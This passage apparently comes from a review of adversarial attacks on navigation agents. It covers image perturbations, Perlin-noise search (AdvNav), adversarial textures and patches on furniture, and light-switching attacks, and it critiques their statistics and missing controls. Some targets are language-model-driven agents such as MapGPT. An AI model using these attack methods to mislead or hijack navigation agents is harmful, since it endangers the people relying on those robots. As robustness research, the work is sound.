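| Depth, Habitat test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

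Every pattern did serious damage, even though the agents still had an accurate signal of the goal's location. The evidence that the new gradient improves on the ordinary method is much narrower and comes mostly from Gibson with depth images, where the success rate was 0.44 under the ordinary pattern and 0.05 under the goal-based one. The three methods tied in the Habitat test scenes with depth images, and the ordinary pattern had already brought success to zero in Matterport3D with colour images. Ying and colleagues write that the goal-based pattern lowered reward, success and SPL the most in almost all the Gibson and Matterport3D tests. This holds for depth images, but with colour images the reward-based pattern lowered the agent's average reward more in both collections.

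A second experiment gives better support. In the Habitat test scenes with depth images, Ying and colleagues increased the number of runs used to compute the pattern from 5 to 15. The reward-based pattern then cut success to 0.16, while success stayed at 0.49 with the ordinary pattern and 0.47 with the goal-based one. Extra frames from the undisturbed agent didn't help the ordinary method, as the theory predicts. But a different version worked best in Gibson. The results tables give only one figure per setting, so they don't show how much it would vary if the pattern were recomputed from different runs. That variation could be large, because each pattern was computed from so few runs.

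Ying and colleagues give the size of their colour noise as 0.5 but do not state the pixel scale, which affects how to interpret the colour results. If the scale runs from 0 to 255, the noise is so faint that saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase part of it, as in the Atari attacks. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the noise would overwhelm the image, and it would be unsurprising that the agents got lost.

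They also report no control with random noise of the same size. Without one, the table can't show how much of the damage came from the design of the pattern and how much came from the agents never having seen noisy images in training. Comparing the three patterns with each other doesn't separate these two causes, because all three are designed.

### Searching without the network's weights

In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a gradient-free attack on agents that follow verbal directions. They alter the agents' images with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern first used in computer graphics, which they compare to haze or dust on the lens. A few parameters control the pattern's shape, so an attacker can search through shapes by trial and error.

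The search improves a base pattern in rounds. In each round it generates ten candidate textures, adds each in turn to the base and runs the agent through the whole episode. If any candidate beats the current base, the best one becomes part of the new base. If none does, the search keeps the old base and switches between adding and subtracting textures for the next round. It then creates the next ten candidates by mixing and mutating the parameters of the best two. It runs for at most 20 rounds, or 200 trial runs, per instruction.

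To compare candidates, Li, Jiang and colleagues use two scores and a yes-or-no indicator. The trajectory-level score rises when the agent stops further from the goal or its SPL falls:

$$G=\lambda\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta\mathrm{NE})-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta\mathrm{SPL})$$

NE is the distance between the stopping point and the goal, $\Delta$ is the change from the clean run, Norm puts the two terms on a common scale, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The action-level score adds up, over all steps, how close the agent came to a wrong choice:

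$$R=\sum_{t}\left(z_t^{\text{sec}}-z_t^{\text{opt}}\right)$$

$z_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the probability the agent gave to the reference action at step $t$, and $z_t^{\text{sec}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The indicator records whether the agent left the reference route. The search scores the candidate by $G$ if the agent left the route and by $R$ otherwise. Any improvement that involves leaving the route takes precedence over one that only makes the agent less sure.

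Li, Jiang and colleagues mainly attacked HAMT, a network that combines the instruction, the current view and a history of earlier views and actions. They tested it on 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings. They also tested MapGPT, which prompts a large language model with a map and lets it adapt its planned path, on 165 instructions with two different models. They tuned the alternatives under the same query budget. The attack success rate below is the share of instructions that the agent completed with clean images but failed under attack.

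| Alteration | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black patch over part of the view | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Perlin pattern from the search | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

HAMT's SPL fell from 57.7 to 29.4 percent, and its average final distance from the goal grew from 3.9 to 6.1 metres. The search clearly mattered here, since Gaussian noise did less than half as much harm. Against MapGPT, the attack beat tuned Gaussian noise by only 7 to 10 percentage points, so most of the weakness in those agents seems to be a general sensitivity to noisy images.

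These percentages are not comparable with those in Habitat. Ying and colleagues computed a pattern once and used it in hundreds of episodes. Li, Jiang and colleagues fit a new pattern to each instruction by replaying that instruction many times, and they counted an attack as successful if the search found any pattern that worked. This selection may also inflate the MapGPT figures. If a language model chooses differently from one run to the next, some runs would fail with clean images too. The reported no-attack rate of zero doesn't rule this out, because it is zero by definition.

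The size of the Perlin noise is even less clear than that of the Habitat patterns. Li, Jiang and colleagues cap the change to any pixel at $\epsilon$ but don't give its value. As evidence that the noise is unobtrusive, they use LPIPS, a score from a neural network that estimates how different two images look to people. In the examples they show, AdvNav's images scored lower than those of the alternatives, meaning they were closer to the originals. A viewer might well notice this kind of haze and think nothing of it, so unobtrusive noise isn't necessarily imperceptible.

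### Random noise, dirt and dead cameras

Cameras can also fail without an attacker, and tests of such faults give some idea of what the missing random-noise control might have shown. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) trained end-to-end agents on clean images, tested them on about 1,100 episodes per task in simulated apartments, and then degraded the colour images at the highest of five severity levels. Speckle noise is random grain that is stronger in bright areas, and spatter imitates dirt or drops of water on the lens. The table gives the agents' success rates and the accuracy of their image-encoding network in classifying ordinary photographs, both in percent.

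| Fault | Photographs classified correctly | Point-goal, colour | Point-goal, colour and clean depth | Object-goal, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 |

Visible random speckle noise alone cut successes in point-goal navigation by nearly a third, and simulated dirt cut them by two thirds. The colour agents in Habitat did worse than this under every designed pattern, but the simulators, agents and success thresholds differ, and nobody can match the noise levels without knowing the pixel scale. The speckle result makes it plausible that a random pattern would have done some of the same damage, but it doesn't show how much. There is no such comparison for the depth agents, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the depth images clean.

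The first two columns of figures also show that the number of misclassified images is a poor predictor of the number of failed journeys. Speckle noise hurt classification more than spatter did, but it hurt navigation much less. A point-goal agent doesn't need to identify what it sees as long as it can find the free space in front of it.

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) went further in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* and turned a simulated robot's camera image black inside certain rectangles of a 10 by 10 metre maze. To isolate the effect, they also removed all obstacles and put a 3 by 3 metre blackout area around a goal in the centre. An agent trained with PPO had reached the goal in all 100 clean runs, but with the blackout it succeeded 5 times, because it usually stopped moving once the image went black. Three other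 kinds of agent also failed in nearly all their runs, even though one had a memory, another had an internal model of its surroundings, and the goal had been in the same place in every training episode. A PPO agent trained with blackouts succeeded 75 times, but it did so by circling blindly until it happened to reach the goal, which would have been dangerous among obstacles.

The PPO agent also tended to wait when its laser range readings were noisy. When the noisy area measured 7 by 7 metres, successes in the maze fell from 79 to 26 out of 100, but in half of the runs the agent neither arrived nor crashed before the time limit.

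### When a wrong step becomes a wrong route

An agent that freezes, one that crashes and one that walks into the wrong room all get the same score for success, so finding out how an image perturbation affects the choice of route requires looking at the path.

One of AdvNav's two scores measures the individual steps and the other measures the path, so attacks with the same step score can have different effects on the path. Suppose a route has five steps and the agent always takes the action it considers most likely. If the reference action leads the best alternative by 0.1 at every step, $R$ is −0.5 and the agent stays on its route. If the reference action leads by 0.3 at four steps and trails by 0.7 at the fifth, $R$ is again −0.5, but the agent leaves the route. A single large loss of confidence may therefore divert the agent even when many small ones do not.

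The action-level score guided the search better than the trajectory-level score. In a smaller test on HAMT by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 23.4 percent of cases using random search with no feedback, 30.9 percent using the trajectory-level score alone, 45.7 percent using the action-level score alone, and 47.9 percent using both. (The percentages fit whole numbers out of 94, so the last difference is probably two instructions.) The trajectory-level score often doesn't change until the agent fails, so it gives the search little guidance. The action-level score can show the right action's lead shrinking before then, which means the pattern is getting closer to causing a failure. These results show that the action-level score helps an attacker find harmful patterns, but not that the resulting failures consist of many small errors.

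*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on Atari agents that are timed for moments when the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions is large. In Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters unless the ball is close to the paddle. In five games, the timed attacks did as much damage as attacking every frame, while altering only about a quarter as many frames. For a robot, the gap would probably be large just before it hits a wall, but it might be small at a junction, where an agent can be nearly indifferent between two corridors even though its choice determines the next twenty steps.

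In the same work, Lin and colleagues came closest to controlling where an agent ends up. They picked a target state, planned a series of actions leading there with a network that predicts future frames, and altered one frame at a time so that the agent would take the next planned action. They replanned after each step. The agent reached the target state more than 70 percent of the time. A universal perturbation can't do this, because the attacker can't use it to make the agent turn left now and right ten steps later.

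The rewards suggest that some of the attacked agents in Habitat got stuck and others went astray, but averages can't show how many did each. Ying and colleagues tie reward to the agent's distance from the goal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a reward of this type that also subtracts 0.01 per step. If the Habitat agents had the same penalty, an agent that turned in place for all 500 steps would lose 5 points. The colour agents in Gibson averaged −4.98 under the ordinary pattern and −5.24 under the reward-based one, which is about what agents would score if they went nowhere, or wandered and finished roughly as far from the goal as they began. Of the two attacked runs that Ying and colleagues plot, one scored −4.78 and the other −14.38, so the second must have taken the agent well away from its goal.

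Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that agents given blurred or grainy images collided more often and didn't get as close to the goal, so they weren't simply failing to stop on arrival. Stopping was a real problem only in object-goal navigation. Giving the colour agent a perfect stopping rule raised its success rate by 7.1 percentage points with clean images and 13.9 points with blurred images and a drifting motor. In those extra cases, the agent had already been able to reach the goal but had failed to stop correctly.

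Altered images can make a map-building agent take much less direct routes even when it reaches its goal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested Occupancy Anticipation, a map-building agent that won the point-goal part of the 2020 Habitat Challenge. With colour input and otherwise perfect conditions, spatter cut its success rate from 88.9 to 47.5 percent and lengthened its average episode from 241 to 728 steps. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of successful runs, where 1 means the shortest possible path. Spatter reduced this agent's directness from 0.80 to 0.39. It reduced the end-to-end colour agent's directness only from 0.84 to 0.74, although far fewer of that agent's runs succeeded.

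One explanation is that the map-building agent kept replanning around obstacles that weren't there and often got through in the end, after long detours. However, part of the contrast arises because the end-to-end agents had only 300 steps, so their longest detours counted as failures. These were also ordinary faults, not patterns chosen to do the most damage. MapGPT did face a designed pattern, and its map did not protect it, but Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test the same agent without the map.

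A more direct test would be to remove the perturbation partway through an episode, such as after the first junction. If the agent soon recovers, the attack had disturbed only its movements, but if it continues down the wrong corridor, the attack had changed its route.

### What direct access to the image leaves out

In all the attacks above, the experimenter adds numbers to an image inside a computer. This shows that harmful patterns exist for these networks, but not that anyone could deliver them to a robot. Ying and colleagues suggest putting a sticker on the lens, but it would be too close to be in focus, so fine detail would blur. A sticker can also block or tint light, but it can't brighten one pixel and darken the next at will. AdvNav's smooth haze would probably survive these limits better, though Li, Jiang and colleagues didn't try it on a camera.

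The attackers in these experiments also have more information than someone watching a real robot, who sees only its movements during a single run. For the Habitat patterns, they had access to the victim's network. AdvNav doesn't need the network's weights, but it uses the probability of every action at every step, the correct route and the agent's final distance from the goal. It can also return the agent to the start up to 200 times, with the building unchanged.

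Real robots often have more than one sensor. In point-goal navigation, spatter on the colour camera barely affected Chattopadhyay and colleagues' agents that also had clean depth images, which had a success rate of 98.9 percent. Depth images gave less protection under the noisier conditions of the Habitat Challenge, where the map-building agent's success rate fell from 65.9 to 41.6 percent. Ying and colleagues attacked agents that each had only one kind of image, and the attack covered all of it.

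Neither navigation attack was tested for physical harm. Ying and colleagues report reward, success and success weighted by path length (SPL), but not collisions. HAMT and MapGPT move between fixed viewpoints on a graph, so no image perturbation could make them hit a wall.

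## Simulated scenes whose objects or lighting are altered

An attacker who repaints a sofa changes the scene itself, but the sofa takes up the same floor space as before. In the earlier model, the transition rule stays the same and only the observation changes, as with an image perturbation. Appearance attacks therefore help to separate two effects of an added box, which puts something unfamiliar in view and also blocks the way. If a robot goes astray beside a repainted sofa, blocking can't be the reason.

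An ideal experiment would run an agent along the same route past a sofa with its original look, a random pattern and an optimised pattern. Comparing the first two runs would show how much an unfamiliar look matters, and comparing the last two would show how much the optimised design adds. Another run, with the sofa replaced by a plain box in the middle of the corridor, would test the effect of blocking the route. Five studies of simulated indoor agents cover parts of this comparison. Four alter objects and one alters the lighting, but none adds an obstacle.

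### Designing a texture for a moving camera

A pattern on a real surface changes size and shape in the image as the agent moves, unlike a universal perturbation. For example, in a 256-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a poster half a metre wide fills 64 pixels of the width from 1 metre away, but only about 13 from 5 metres away. Fine detail that fools a network up close may disappear at a distance, so the attack may have to work from nearly all the distances and angles at which a driving robot sees the poster.

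Attackers therefore optimise the texture $T$ over many viewpoints at once:

$$T^*=\arg\max_{T}\ \mathbb E_{v\sim V}\left[\ell\big(f(R(T,v))\big)\right]$$

$R(T,v)$ is the image that a renderer (a program that draws a 3D scene) produces from viewpoint $v$ with texture $T$, $f$ is the victim's network, and $\ell$ is higher the closer the network's output is to what the attacker wants. $V$ is the set of viewpoints, and a separate limit or penalty usually keeps $T$ close to the original texture. The renderer has to be differentiable so that the attacker can calculate how each pixel would change if one spot of the texture became slightly brighter. The attacker renders several views, changes the texture a little in the direction that raises the average of $\ell$, and repeats. Because the attacker optimizes the average, the final texture may not be the best one for any single view.

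The choice of viewpoints depends on the attack's purpose. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, want to hide an object from a robot searching for it. They place virtual cameras in circles around the object and keep the views in which the network recognises it confidently. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, want to lead an agent along a route they have chosen, so they render views from the point where the agent meets the altered object and from the next two points on that route.

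Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, calculate how strongly each recent view contributed to the agent's decision and alter the objects in the three most important views. They then optimise each object's texture from five positions a metre away. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, give more weight to views in which the object is large and easy to detect. They process the views one by one and reject any change that would disturb the previous view too much.

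Two of the studies measured the effect of optimising a patch for more viewpoints. Chen and colleagues put a patch on a television, and the detector missed the television in 74 percent of views when the patch was optimised for one view and in 89 percent when it was optimised for 20. They describe the test set as 100 new views, but every percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of views out of 121, so the test may have included the views used for optimisation.

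Yang and colleagues found a larger difference. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 4.1 percent of test cases when they rendered only the first viewpoint, 12.2 percent when they rendered two, and 19.0 percent when they rendered three. In their main, larger test, agents ended there in 3.7 percent of cases even with the original textures, so a texture designed for one view had almost no effect on the destination.

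### Hiding or renaming the goal

Chen and colleagues attacked a modular object-goal agent that uses a network called Mask R-CNN to outline and name the objects in each image. With white-box access to that network, they designed a patch for each of six kinds of goal object, in one scanned home per kind. They optimised the patch's colours first, then the opacity of each part. For comparison, they ran Liu and colleagues' method, called camouflage, which repaints the whole object. The table gives success rates and SPL in percent.

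| Goal | Success, no attack | Success, camouflage | Success, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 14.8 |
| Plant | 93.8 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 26.6 | 8.0 |
| Bed | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 55.8 | 46.4 |
| Chair | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| Sofa | 100 | 100 | 78.6 | 57.3 | 42.2 |
| Toilet | 81.3 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| Average | 94.9 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 51.9 | 31.0 |

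The paper's summary gives the average fall in success as 22.39 percent, but this figure is in percentage points. The rate fell from 94.85 to 72.46 percent, a relative drop of 23.6 percent. The average is probably based on few episodes. Chen and colleagues describe 100 test episodes for each kind of object, which would give whole percentages, but they report figures such as 93.75 and 94.11. These match 15 out of 16 and 16 out of 17, so the 100 episodes may have been the total for all six objects. If so, a single episode could change the result for the plant or the bed by about 6 points.

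The television results show that a moving agent is much harder to fool than a detector. Camouflage made the detector miss the television in 85 percent of views, yet the agent still found it in every episode. Hiding an object from most viewpoints may achieve nothing if the agent passes one of the others. The patch with learned opacity raised the misses to 98 percent, and success fell to 60 percent. If an agent got ten independent views of the television, the probability of missing it in all ten would be about 0.20 under camouflage and 0.85 with the patch. Real views aren't independent, since neighbouring frames look alike, but the calculation shows why a small rise in detection failures can matter so much.

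These agents failed because they didn't recognise their goal. In one example, the agent still hadn't recognised the television after 499 steps. An agent that overlooks its goal keeps exploring and takes a different route, so the patch didn't have to interfere with steering. This also happened in successful runs. For the bed, success stayed the same but SPL fell from 55.8 to 46.4, which means successful routes became less direct.

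The attack in the study by Xie and colleagues makes agents mistake one object for another. All four agents build a map from colour and depth images and label its contents with a vision-language model, a network that matches images to words. To find a chair, the agent looks up the place on the map that best matches the word "chair". The attack changes the points that represent an object until the model matches it to a different word, while penalties keep its colour and shape close to the original. In one example, the model scored "chair" at 0.44 before the attack and "table" at 0.81 afterwards.

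Xie and colleagues replaced the recorded images of the object with altered ones and rebuilt the map from them. They intend the method for painted or 3D-printed objects, but in the experiment they delivered the attack through stored data. The wrong label stays on the map, like the false obstacle that a modular robot records and never checks again. For each agent and dataset, they chose 20 scenes, with 10 objects per scene and 10 instructions per object. They report that their attack disrupted navigation more than four earlier attacks did. Most of the tests were white-box. The attack was much weaker when they designed an object against one agent's model and tested it on an agent with a different model, but it still did about as much damage as the earlier attacks did with white-box access.

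Some of the instructions named several objects to visit in order. Altering the first object also made the agent do worse on later ones, because it had gone to a part of the building where they were less likely to be. Altering the last object affected performance only on that object. Since the later objects looked the same as before, this is fairly direct evidence that misperceiving one object can cause failures on others by leading the agent to the wrong place.

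### Making the agent stop or take another route

Liu and colleagues attacked agents that walk through a simulated house to answer a question such as what colour the car is. They altered textures to make the agent stop too early, changing no pixel in the rendered image by more than 32 brightness levels out of 255. They designed the textures with white-box access to an agent called PACMAN. In episodes that began 50 steps from the target, PACMAN covered about 33 percent of the initial distance without the attack and 2 percent with it.

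Some attacked agents must have walked in the wrong direction rather than just stopping early, because in episodes that began 30 steps away, they finished further from the target, on average, than they had started. In episodes that began 10 steps away, the attack barely changed the average final distance, from 1.05 to 1.06, but worsened the closest approach from 0.26 to 0.90. The final distance understates the attack's effect here because the undisturbed agent had come close to its target and then moved away again.

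The same textures also worked against an agent with no memory. Over 50 steps, it normally reduced its distance to the destination by 1.51, but under attack it made no progress on average. This agent can't store a plan, so its failure must come from its responses to single images. An appearance attack can therefore keep an agent from its destination without changing a stored plan. The experiment doesn't show whether PACMAN, which has a memory, failed in the same way.

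Yang and colleagues come closest to testing a choice of route. They attacked HAMT, the direction-following agent that AdvNav also attacked. They repainted an existing chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or television that filled at least 40 percent of one of the agent's 36 views. The attack was white-box and required a 3D model of the building. They optimised each texture on some instructions and tested it on others, whereas AdvNav fitted its noise to each test instruction. In each test, they first moved the agent along the correct route to the altered object, then let it choose its own steps.

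The 273 test cases for R2R, a set of short instructions, involve 68 objects in 39 buildings, according to the *Supplementary Material of Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*. The 254 cases for RxR, which has longer instructions and routes, involve only 20 objects in 9 buildings, so the RxR results depend more on a few pieces of furniture. All figures below are percentages of test cases.

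| Outcome | R2R, original texture | R2R, altered texture | RxR, original texture | RxR, altered texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Texture designed to stop the agent* | | | | |
| Stopped at once | 1.0 | 76.0 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| *Texture designed to redirect the agent* | | | | |
| Ended at the attacker's destination | 3.7 | 21.6 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| Reached it at any time | 11.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 | 78.7 |
| Ended at the instructed destination | 82.4 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 25.6 |

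On R2R, stopping the agent was much easier than redirecting it. Stopping it takes one wrong decision, while redirecting it takes several in a row and then a stop in the right place. On RxR, agents often passed the attacker's destination and kept walking. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents trained on long routes tend not to stop early, which would also explain why the stopping attack had so little effect on RxR.

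The drop in the normal success rate overstates how much control the attacker had over the agent. With altered textures on R2R, 53.9 percent of agents ended at the instructed destination and 21.6 percent at the attacker's, so at least 24 percent ended at neither.

Arriving at the attacker's destination still shows that the agent followed a different route, which a fall in success can't show, but it doesn't show that the agent changed its route in a single decision. The optimised texture influenced three successive viewpoints, and the attack nearly failed when Yang and colleagues optimised it for only one of them, which suggests that the texture had to keep influencing the agent as it walked. Consistent with this, the attacked path came closer to the attacker's route when the object filled more of the view, and this relationship was stronger for the object's average size along the whole route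 than for its size at the first viewpoint.

Whether the instruction mentioned the altered object made no detectable difference. If the attack worked mainly by hiding landmarks, altering a sofa should matter more when the instruction mentions it. The texture seems to work more by directing the agent. However, the test may have missed a small difference, and other research cited by Yang and colleagues suggests that agents of this kind are generally poor at connecting words with objects.

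### Steady light and switched light

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attacked two agents by controlling one light for the whole simulated home, leaving the objects unchanged. The agents were SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths, and FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers used 200 episodes of finding an object, 200 of finding one and picking it up, and 172 of visiting every room. These total 572, although the paper's introduction gives 576. The attacks were black-box, but the attacker knew the agent's position and heading and the goal's location.

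The steady attack looks for one harmful brightness for the whole episode. In each round, the attacker runs the episode twice, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker than the current setting, and usually moves towards the setting with the higher score:

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{t}{N}\,d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the goal at step $t$ of an $N$-step episode. Later steps count for more because Li, Tang and colleagues expect agents to correct early errors. The search ends the first time the agent fails.

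The switching attack starts from the brightness found by the steady attack and turns the light fully on or off during the episode. At each step, the attacker works out what the agent would do next in either light and flips the switch if that would turn the agent further from the goal's direction. One control flips the switch equally often but at random moments. Another never switches and uses a single random brightness for each episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes that the agent completed in normal light but failed under attack.

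| Agent and task | Random steady light | Searched steady light | With random switching | With timed switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.2 | 60.4 | 85.8 | 96.2 |
| SPOC, fetch object | 75.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.8 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| FLaRe, fetch object | 17.3 | 68.8 | 74.3 | 93.6 |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.1 | 57.5 | 70.1 | 74.8 |

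Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial. Their results support this for FLaRe's fetching task, where timing the switches added 19 points over switching at random, and to some extent for SPOC's search for objects, where it added 10. In the room-visiting tasks, random switching caused most of the damage, and timing added only 1 to 5 points.

The steady and switching attacks don't reliably separate errors in global decisions from errors in local ones. The steady attack uses the whole path to choose its brightness, but the light changes every image, so it could cause a wrong choice of room, a long series of bad turns or a failure to recognise the goal. The success rate doesn't distinguish these. The switching attack chooses each flip by its effect on the next action, but it counts any turn away from the goal as an error, and in a building the way to the goal often starts with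 a turn away from it, towards a door. Neither attack was scored by comparing the agent's route with the correct one.

SPOC's searches for an object averaged 115 steps in normal light, 131 in steady harmful light and 234 with timed switching. Many of these agents evidently kept moving without finding the object. FLaRe's room visits shortened slightly under the steady attack, from 196 to 181 steps, although far more of them failed. Some of those agents may have decided too early that they had seen every room.

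Limiting the number of switches gives better evidence about single actions. Allowing one switch raised FLaRe's failure rate from 68.8 to 84.4 percent in the fetching task and from 57.5 to 68.5 percent in the room-visiting task. In SPOC's object search, one switch raised the failure rate only from 60.4 to 63.2 percent, so nearly all of the extra damage needed many switches. A single switch from on to off leaves the home dark for the rest of the episode, so its effect lasts beyond one step. Allowing a second switch, which could turn the light back on, left FLaRe's failure rate in fetching at 84.4 percent. This weakly suggests that lasting darkness wasn't necessary, unless those agents had already failed before the light came back on.

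Chance may account for part of every figure in the table. For SPOC's object search, the percentages fit 23 failures out of 99 under random light, 56 out of 102 with an altered wall texture, and 64 out of 106 under light found by search. The denominator is the number of episodes the agent completed without an attack, so it should be the same in all three cases. Apparently the agent doesn't always behave the same way when it repeats an episode. A search that stops at the first failure will therefore count accidental failures too. If an agent failed 5 percent of repeat runs by chance, it would have a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 runs.

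The switching results seem to include the same advantage. For SPOC's fetching task, the average episode length is exactly the same with and without switching, which suggests that Li, Tang and colleagues counted episodes that had already failed under steady light and tried switching only on the rest, giving those another chance to fail. Repeating each episode equally often in normal light would show how many of the failures are due to the altered light. This problem affects the comparison between random and timed switching less, because both used the same number of switches and started from the same steady attack.

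### What an unoptimised change would have done

Of the five studies, only the lighting study clearly tested an unoptimised version of its attack on navigation. The studies of altered objects mostly compare a designed appearance with the original or another designed one.

| Study | Main error | Unoptimised version in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stopped early or walked away | Gaussian noise, in a small separate test |
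| Chen and colleagues | Overlooked the goal | Random patch, tested on the detector only |
| Yang and colleagues | Stopped or followed another route | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Took one object for another | None |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Failed the task; wrong turns not counted | Random brightness and random switching |

A patch with a random texture on the television raised the share of views in which the detector missed it from 19 to 30 percent, while the best designed patch raised it to 98 percent. The design therefore accounts for most of the effect on the detector. Chen and colleagues didn't test how the random patch affected navigation, but the effect would probably have been small, since even camouflage that hid the television in 85 percent of views didn't stop the agent from finding it.

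While testing a defence, Liu and colleagues compared designed textures with Gaussian noise on 110 questions in five houses. The undefended agent answered 5.7 percent correctly with the designed textures and 22.1 percent with the noise. Its final distance from the target was 1.39 with the textures and 1.20 with the noise. The comparison doesn't include the agent's score on the same questions with neither alteration, so it shows that the designed textures did more harm than random noise, but not how much harm the noise did by itself.

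The missing control matters most for the study by Yang and colleagues, because an oddly coloured sofa might confuse HAMT whatever its pattern. Such confusion could plausibly explain some of the fall in ordinary success. It is much less likely to explain why the agent more often reached a destination the attacker had picked in advance, since random confusion should not lead it to that place in particular. It is also much less likely to explain the rise in immediate stops from 1 to 76 percent, although an unfamiliar image could conceivably make an agent stop more often.

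### Who judged whether the changes look natural

None of the five studies reports asking people whether the altered scenes looked natural. Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their patches look more natural than camouflage, and support it with side-by-side images. They leave testing human perception to future work.

The pictures and the navigation results also come from different software. Chen and colleagues designed and displayed the partly transparent patches in the Mitsuba renderer, but ran the agent in Habitat, which can't render transparent materials. They acknowledge that the patch looks more conspicuous in Habitat. They therefore measured the 22.39-point fall with a more visible patch than the one they present as natural.

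Their opacity tests suggest that the trade-off is real. With the optimised texture at a uniform opacity of 20 percent, which they describe as nearly invisible, the detector missed the television in 22 percent of views, compared with 19 percent without a patch. At 60 percent opacity, the detector missed it in 91 percent of views.

The other studies of objects limit the size of the change instead of measuring how it looks. Yang and colleagues allow each colour value to move by up to 30 percent of its range, which can turn a grey sofa visibly pink or green. Reducing the limit to 10 percent lowered arrivals at the attacker's destination only from 19.0 to 16.3 percent, so a less garish texture may work nearly as well. Liu and colleagues write that their altered objects are unambiguous to people, meaning that a person would still recognise them, but that person could easily notice the alteration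 too.

Li, Tang and colleagues criticise unusual textures as unrealistic and present lighting as an ordinary feature of homes. A constant, slightly dim light is ordinary, but their most damaging attack can involve flipping the light switch at any step of an episode, and anyone in the room would notice the flicker. When limited to three switches, the attack made SPOC fail in 65 percent of the object searches it had completed in normal light, compared with 96 percent when the number of switches was unlimited.

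## Obstacles added to grid maps and simple simulations

Several early tests of added obstacles used a square grid in which every cell is either free or blocked, a much simpler world than a scanned home. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, tested grids of up to 100 by 100 cells and introduced the terms "implicit" and "dominant" for the two kinds of attack. Implicit examples make invisible changes to the whole of an image or other input, while dominant examples add obstacles that change what the robot senses where it stands.

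An implicit adversarial example is said to contain "global" information, and a dominant one "local" information. These labels describe how much of the information an attack changes, not whether it disrupts the choice of route or the next step. For example, noise across a whole camera frame may only make a robot turn left instead of right, while an obstacle sensed in one cell may send it to another part of the map. The labels also fit cameras poorly because even a whole frame shows only part of a building.

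At each step, the robot in this study learns whether there is an obstacle at its position, which directions are open and whether it has reached the goal. It has no camera and never receives an image, so Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that invisible noise can't work against it. They reasoned from the robot's input and did not test such noise. A real robot would need a camera or laser to detect free and blocked cells, and noise could enter through that sensor.

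### Placing a baffle across the route

The robot learned to navigate with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of an agent train in parallel and update one shared network. The network gives the probability of each action and estimates the value of each position, meaning the reward the agent can still expect from there. The attack is white-box because it reads these values for the whole map.

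After training, the values are lowest near the start and near obstacles and highest near the goal. Chen, Niu and colleagues had found by experiment that short walls, which they call baffles, could disrupt the agent. The baffles that did so lay across the part of the map where the value rises fastest, so the researchers turned this observation into a procedure.

They begin by turning the hillside upside down, replacing each value $V$ with $V_{\max}-V$. From the start, they move downhill in small steps, always in the steepest direction, and record the points they pass. They then fit a smooth curve to those points:

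$$y=a_0+a_1x+\dots+a_kx^k$$

Next, they find the existing obstacle closest to the curve on each side and shift a copy of the curve to meet it. The strip between the two copies is the "gradient band". If only one side has obstacles, the edge of the map helps set the other limit. Finally, they draw a baffle across the band along each row and each column in turn. A map of $N$ by $N$ cells gives $2(N-1)$ altered maps.

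A trained agent roughly follows the steepest path up the hillside, so the procedure amounts to putting a wall across the agent's expected route. An attacker without access to the network might do as well by watching one trip and blocking the path, but the study doesn't test this.

The baffles are supposed to leave a way round, but the procedure that generates them does not check for one, and a baffle that closed the last open route would count as a successful attack.

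### Lost or merely late

Chen, Niu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent doesn't reach the goal or takes too long. They combine the two criteria in one score:

$$F=\omega_1\max(0,\,T-\varepsilon)+\omega_2 d$$

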